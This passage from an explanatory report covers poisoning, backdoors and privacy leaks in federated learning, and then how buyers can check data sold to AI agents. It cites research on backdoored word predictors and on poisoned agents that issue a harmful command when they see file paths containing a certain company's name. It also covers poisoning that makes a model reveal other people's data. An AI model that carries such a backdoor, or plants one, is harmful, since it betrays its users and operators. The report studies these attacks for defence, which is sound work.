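The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If a dishonest hospital contributes data from 250 patients, a guarantee for each patient allows the enormous factor in the last row. A guarantee for each hospital treats the entire contribution as one record and allows a factor of only 1.1. But the noise then has to hide the influence of a whole hospital, so the model can learn much less from a group of ten hospitals.

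Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this trade-off in their word predictor. Each round had 1,000 participants, and the system scaled down any update that exceeded a size limit, then added noise to the average. The backdoor still worked for some sentences when 50 of the participants were attackers. Settings strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's normal accuracy.

Zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy can work together. Differential privacy requires every update to stay within a size limit, but a dishonest participant can ignore the instruction to shrink theirs. A zero-knowledge proof of the update's size lets the server enforce the limit without seeing the update. Lycklama and colleagues expect the noise added for differential privacy to weaken rare-case backdoors too, since it makes rare examples harder to memorise. The same noise would make the model worse at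 recognising genuine rare cases.

### Poison that makes a model leak private data

Poisoned data is harder to find when contributions are private, and it can also weaken that privacy. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who contributes poisoned data can make the trained model reveal more about other people's data.

Suppose an attacker already knows most of a patient's medical record and wants to find out whether a hospital used it for training. The attacker contributes several copies of the record with the wrong diagnosis. The model learns the wrong diagnosis from these copies, but less strongly if the hospital's data includes the true record. The attacker then queries the model about the patient, and lower confidence in the wrong diagnosis suggests that the hospital used the record. Without the poisoned copies, one record among thousands might have had too little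 effect to notice.

The researchers also tested attacks that infer a missing detail of someone's record, and attacks that extract private text from language models.

Secure aggregation can't prevent these leaks, because the attacker learns from the finished model without needing to see individual updates. Limiting the size of updates may not help either, since a few mislabelled records can produce an update that looks normal.

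Differential privacy protects much better against leaks than against poisoning. Its guarantee for a patient's record holds whatever the other records contain, even if 250 of them are poisoned. With an ε of 0.1, adding that record changes the probability of any training result by a factor of at most about 1.1, which limits what an attacker can learn about the patient. An attacker who wants to change the model can use the combined effect of all the poisoned records, and the maximum factor grows with each one.

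The server can attack participants too. Bell and colleagues cite work in which a malicious server sends specially designed models to particular participants, so that the sum reveals their data. As a defence, participants can compare cryptographic hashes of the models they received. If the hashes differ, the server has not sent everyone the same model.

### Language models and agents

The largest model in Bell and colleagues' training tests had 818,000 parameters. In a separate test, a laptop took about five minutes to process an update with a million numbers and produce its proofs. The time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the update, so a language model with a billion parameters would take more than three days per round. Participants could instead fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, as many developers already do. With a million of these, each round would take about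 five minutes.

The checks would need fewer resources if the server's work were split between two organisations that don't share what they receive. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that this has been hard to arrange, even with an outside non-profit as the partner.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained with differential privacy. Google likened its quality to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, which gives a sense of how much quality is lost. The guarantee uses an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, along with a very small δ. Even without the δ, ten poisoned sequences could multiply the probability of a training outcome by up to e^20, or about 485 million. The guarantee can therefore protect a private passage that appears in one sequence, but it sets no useful limit on poisoning.

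Federated learning is an obvious fit for agents, because the records of their work can contain private e-mails, files and commands. But agents could also be vulnerable to the slow attack. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned agents issued a harmful command when they saw file paths with a certain company's name. If no honest participant's data includes that name, no honest update would correct the behaviour. This vulnerability is inferred from the tests on images, and the attack might take many more rounds on a language model. A size limit would still prevent one participant from planting the command in a single round, giving the operator more time to test the shared model for it.

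## Selling insights from data that buyers cannot see

Hospitals that train a model together all benefit if it is accurate. But a hospital that sells answers from its records earns as much from false answers as from true ones, at least until someone discovers that they are false.

Suppose a hospital group sells answers to AI agents. An insurer's agent pays $50 to learn what share of patients over 65 return to hospital within a month of a hip operation, and the reply is 9%. The agent can't tell whether that figure comes from 40,000 genuine records, from records that a manager altered to hide a bad surgical unit, or from no records at all.

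Inspecting the records would breach the patients' privacy. It would also let the insurer work out the answer without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962: buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to buy it. Inventors can avoid the paradox with a patent, which lets them publish an invention and still charge for its use. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, so it has to let buyers use the data without seeing it.

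### Clean rooms and visiting programs

A data clean room is a cloud service where companies combine their data under rules about which analyses may run and what information may leave the service. The insurer could upload its customer list, and the service would match it with the hospitals' patient lists and return only totals.

A clean room does not check whether the data is right. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, these services are not meant to isolate data or ensure its quality. Many give both companies full access to all the data by default, so privacy depends on settings that somebody has to choose and monitor. If the rules are loose, the insurer can cheat too, by requesting a total with and without one customer and subtracting one from the other to work out that customer's data, unless the service adds noise for differential privacy.

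The buyer's evidence is a log of the analyses that ran. Because the insurer paid for some of these operations itself, it can also compare the hospitals' figures for its own customers with its bills, but it cannot check the figures for other patients this way.

Ocean Protocol, a project for trading data, uses a method called compute-to-data, which runs the buyer's program where the data is held. According to Ocean Protocol's *Architecture*, the buyer chooses a dataset and a program, the software validates the order, and the program runs in an isolated environment created for that job. The records stay with the seller, and the buyer receives only the output. The seller must approve each program in advance, since a dishonest buyer could write one that copies the records into its output.

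Ocean Protocol's *Compute-to-Data in Ocean Market* presents the method as protection against buyers who would republish the data. Buyers get much less protection, because they can see that a job finished and what it produced, but not whether the input was genuine. The hospital group could run a legitimate program on an invented file, and the output would look normal. It could also refuse to approve a program that searches the records for signs of fabrication.

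### Scoring a seller's contribution before paying

Li and Li (2023), in *martFL*, designed a marketplace that lets the buyer test a contribution before buying it. It works like federated learning, except that the buyer pays. Each seller trains the buyer's model on private data and offers the resulting update for sale. One round has these steps:

1. The buyer trains the model on a small dataset of its own and sends the sellers this reference update in encrypted form.
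2. Each seller commits to its own update, so that it cannot swap it later, and calculates how closely it matches the reference. The encryption allows this calculation without revealing the reference.
3. The buyer decrypts the scores, rejects the outliers and assigns each remaining seller a weight.
4. The buyer publishes the weights in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically, and deposits the sellers' reward plus a penalty.
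5. The chosen sellers hand over their updates, and the buyer combines them.
6. The buyer publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it combined the updates with the published weights. If the proof fails, the sellers receive the penalty as well as the reward.

The score is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two updates:

score = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

In this formula, u is the reference and v is the seller's update. If u changes two parameters by 3 and 4 and v changes them by 4 and 3, the score is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. An update in exactly the opposite direction scores −1. The score does not depend on the update's size, so the buyer needs a separate limit on size.

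A buyer with one-sided data could reject good sellers merely because their data differs from its own. Li and Li therefore let the buyer replace the reference used to evaluate sellers' updates after each round with the purchased update that did best on the buyer's data. They tested this with a buyer whose data came mostly from half of the categories and with sellers of whom 20% also had one-sided data. FLTrust, an earlier method, always compares updates with the buyer's own data. CFFL, another earlier method, needs every update before it can evaluate any of them.

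| Task | martFL: accuracy / updates bought | FLTrust | CFFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 88.8% / 54% | 67.4% / 37% | 76.9% / 100% |
| Sorting news by topic | 79.7% / 36% | 44.1% / 12% | 44.1% / 100% |
| Recognising clothes in pictures | 88.2% / 35% | 87.3% / 33% | 88.4% / 100% |

Li and Li also simulated "free riders", sellers who subtracted one earlier version of the shared model from the next and offered the difference as their own work. As the share of free riders rose from 30% to 80%, accuracy on the question task fell by only 2.8%, and the buyer bought 12% of the updates.

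The scores were worse at preventing payments to sellers who planted a backdoor. When 80% of sellers planted one in an image classification task, the buyer still purchased 49% of the updates. Since only about a fifth of the sellers were honest, more than half of those purchases must have come from attackers. Low weights may have limited the attackers' earnings and their influence on the model. In most tests, martFL had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared.

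The proof in the last step protects the sellers, not the buyer. It shows that the buyer could not give an update a large role in the model while paying for a small one. It does not cover the scoring, which the buyer keeps secret to make it harder to manipulate. A seller therefore cannot check whether a low score was deserved. The proof also cannot stop the buyer from keeping the updates and combining them differently in another model.

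The prototype used models of up to about 3 million parameters, 20 or 30 participants and a blockchain test network. A hospital group and an insurer could run a system of that size. But the buyer needs some reliable data of its own, which a buyer who wants to learn about a rare disease may not have.

### Agents that pay per request

Most sales to agents are likely to be smaller and quicker than this. In July 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced its Monetization Gateway, which is meant to let site owners charge for web pages, datasets and software tools. It uses x402, an open payment protocol. When an agent requests a dataset, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent pays and repeats the request with proof of payment. The server delivers the dataset once another service has verified the payment.

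The agent needs no account with the seller. It pays in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, and payments can be as small as a fraction of a cent. Cloudflare lists the lack of chargebacks as an advantage. This helps sellers, but a buyer who discovers that a dataset is invented cannot reverse the payment. The payment record proves only that money changed hands, so it can't be used to check the data.

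Companies are also trying several ways to pay for web pages that AI systems read. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* compares what triggers a payment. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes how far two Cloudflare products had got by the end of September.

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who determines that it happened | State in late 2026 |
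|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | A crawler fetches a page, at a price of at least $0.001 | Cloudflare's servers | In private beta since July 2025, with Pay Per Use taking its place |
| Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway | An agent requests something that the owner charges for | Cloudflare's servers | Closed beta |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | An AI company uses the content | The AI company, which reports its own use | Beta |
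| Google's pilot | The content "contributes significantly" to an AI answer | Google | Trial with selected publishers |

Cloudflare moved away from charging per crawl because an AI company can fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Payment based on use better reflects the content's value, but a publisher has no independent way to count the answers that drew on its article, so an AI company could report too few. An executive familiar with Google's pilot called its calculations "quite black box", according to Search Engine Journal.

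None of these triggers depends on whether the content is true. Charging per page also creates a new kind of fraud. A crawler trap like Nepenthes, which generates endless pages, could charge $0.001 per page and earn $1,000 from a crawler that accepted the price for a million pages of nonsense. But a company that pays for pages has a record of what it bought from whom, and can stop buying from a site that cheated it.

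Little money seems to have moved so far. Search Engine Journal's *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* describes a site owner's trial of x402, in which five payments went through one morning in September. All payments so far had come from his own agents, in a test currency with no value. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* reports that Cloudflare recorded its first revenue from this group of products in the third quarter of 2026, without giving a figure. Larger deals are still negotiated one at a time. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, and concede that how to value content is "still unresolved".

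### Paying sellers by what they contribute

If several hospitals contribute to one model, somebody has to divide the payment among them. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, bases each share on how much that contribution improves the model. That improvement depends on what the buyer already has, so the method averages it over every order in which the contributions could arrive.

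Suppose two hospitals hold identical data, and a model trained on either copy is worth 6. Whichever copy arrives first adds 6, and the other adds nothing. Each hospital comes first in half of the possible orders, so each earns 3. If one hospital registers a second identity and submits its data again, each of the three copies comes first in a third of the orders and earns 2. The cheating hospital now collects 4 and the honest one 2, although the model is no better. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) used an example with the same proportions to argue that Shapley payments are unsuitable for goods that anyone can copy for free.

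With nine identities, the cheat would collect 5.4 of the 6. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) points out that searching for exact duplicates would not stop this, because the cheat can add a little random noise to each copy. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found the same effect with real data. One party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and another had images of 2 and 8. As the second party submitted more copies of its data, its combined payment rose and the first party's fell.

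Other formulas remove the reward for copying. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends two older ones, among others. Leave-one-out pays each identity what the model would lose without it. The Banzhaf value averages an identity's contribution over all possible groups of the others, giving each group equal weight. In the example with two hospitals, they give these payments:

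| Formula | One identity each: honest / cheat | Cheat has two identities: honest / cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Banzhaf | 3 / 3 | 1.5 / 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The cheat gains nothing under either alternative, but the honest hospital loses income under both. Under the Banzhaf value, a competitor's copying halves the hospital's income. Under leave-one-out, nobody is paid, because removing any one copy would leave the model just as good.

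Another approach pays sellers less the more their data resembles other people's. This discourages copying but also penalises honest agreement. If two hospitals independently find the same side effect, the buyer has good evidence that it is real, but this approach would treat them much like one hospital that had submitted its data twice. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing where the data came from.

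Formulas that resist copying can still fail in other ways. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) cites work in which sellers raised their payments under the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out formulas by making their data appear more valuable than it was. All three formulas also depend on a test of the model's quality. A backdoored model can do well on standard tests, so the formulas would probably pay for poisoned data as if it were clean.

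### Proving that a computation used certain data

A seller can at least prove which data it used. The hospital group first publishes a commitment to its file of records. It then trains a model and produces a zero-knowledge proof, called a proof of training, that the model came from running a stated training program on the committed file.

Such proofs are still too slow for large models. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and training takes thousands of steps. Li and Li avoided most of this computation in martFL by proving only how the buyer combined the updates, and only for a random sample of the parameters.

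Attested hardware is much faster. A special processor runs the program in protected memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It signs a report containing a hash of the program, and the program can add a hash of the data it read. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. Combined with compute-to-data, this would show the insurer that its own program had run on the committed file.

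The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from it using equipment that costs less than $1,000. In some cases, these include the keys that sign these reports. The seller may own the server and so have that access.

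Even a perfect proof covers only what happens after the hospital group commits to its data file. If the group invents 10,000 patients and commits to that file, the training program will still run correctly and the proof will be valid. The proof does prevent the group from quietly changing the file later, or from showing an auditor one file and selling answers from another.

### What a record of origin gives away

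A buyer would want provenance to judge whether the patients are real. A full record might list the clinic, the date, the device and the doctor for every entry. But if a clinic treated only one patient with a rare disease that month, those details identify the patient even without a name. A record of suppliers and filtering steps can also reveal trade secrets, such as where a company gets its best data.

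Publishing hashes in place of the records is not always safe either. Suppose each entry contains only a date of birth and one of 10,000 diagnoses. There are about 40,000 possible dates of birth, so about 400 million possible entries. An ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and compare the results with the published hashes. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping that number secret.

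The EU's AI Act contains a compromise between openness and secrecy. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, they name the largest public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. For data licensed privately from rights holders, companies need only give a general description, which protects business secrets.

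Like a bill of materials, the summary can help trace a poisoned public dataset, but it would probably not reveal 250 pages planted on an obscure domain, because it would not list that domain. The duty to publish a summary covers only general-purpose models, so a hospital group that sells answers from its records would not have to publish one.

A more detailed compromise is to show the full record to an auditor, who gives buyers a signed statement of the findings. This shares the patients' details with one more organisation rather than with every customer.

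### Deposits, audits and hidden test questions

A buyer who cannot see the data can still make cheating expensive. The seller pays a deposit and loses it, along with the proceeds, if someone proves fraud. If p is the chance of getting caught, the seller can expect to earn

(1 − p) × gain from cheating − p × deposit

Cheating is unprofitable on average when the seller's deposit is larger than the gain × (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the chance of getting caught. For a gain of $10,000 and an even chance of getting caught, the deposit has to be more than $10,000. If the chance is one in ten, it has to be more than $90,000, which many small, honest sellers could not afford. The gain can also come from outside the sale, as when a company that makes hip implants might pay far more than $10,000 for a flattering figure. Deposits therefore work only alongside some way of detecting fraud, and somebody both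 sides trust has to decide whether fraud occurred.

The insurer can cheaply detect invented answers by mixing hidden test questions, whose answers it already knows, with the ones it wants answered. It could ask for totals for its own customers, for example. If the seller invents a fifth of its answers at random, ten test questions have an 89% chance of exposing at least one false answer (1 − 0.8^10). If it invents only 2%, the chance falls to 18%. A seller who lies only about one implant would pass every test on other subjects. The test questions must also look like ordinary ones, or the seller will answer only those honestly.

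A trusted third party can audit the records themselves. Suppose the hospital group wants to report that 8% of patients returned when the true figure is 9%. It has 40,000 patients, so it has to alter 400 records, or 1% of them. If an auditor picks 300 records at random and compares each with an independent source, such as the insurer's bills or the family doctor's notes, the chance of finding at least one altered record is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300).

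Audits are much weaker when the product is a trained model, because a few records can be enough to plant a backdoor. If 250 of 10 million records are poisoned, the same sample has less than a 1% chance of including one. The buyer would then also have to rely on tests of the model.

The auditor can sign a hash of the file it examined, and attested hardware can show that later answers came from that file. Buyers need both, because the audit checks whether the data is true and the hardware proves how the answers were computed. This assurance weakens as hospitals add patients whose records nobody has audited, but hidden test questions can cover the time until the next audit. An audit makes sense for a $50 answer only if many buyers share its cost, and if the seller pays for it, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.
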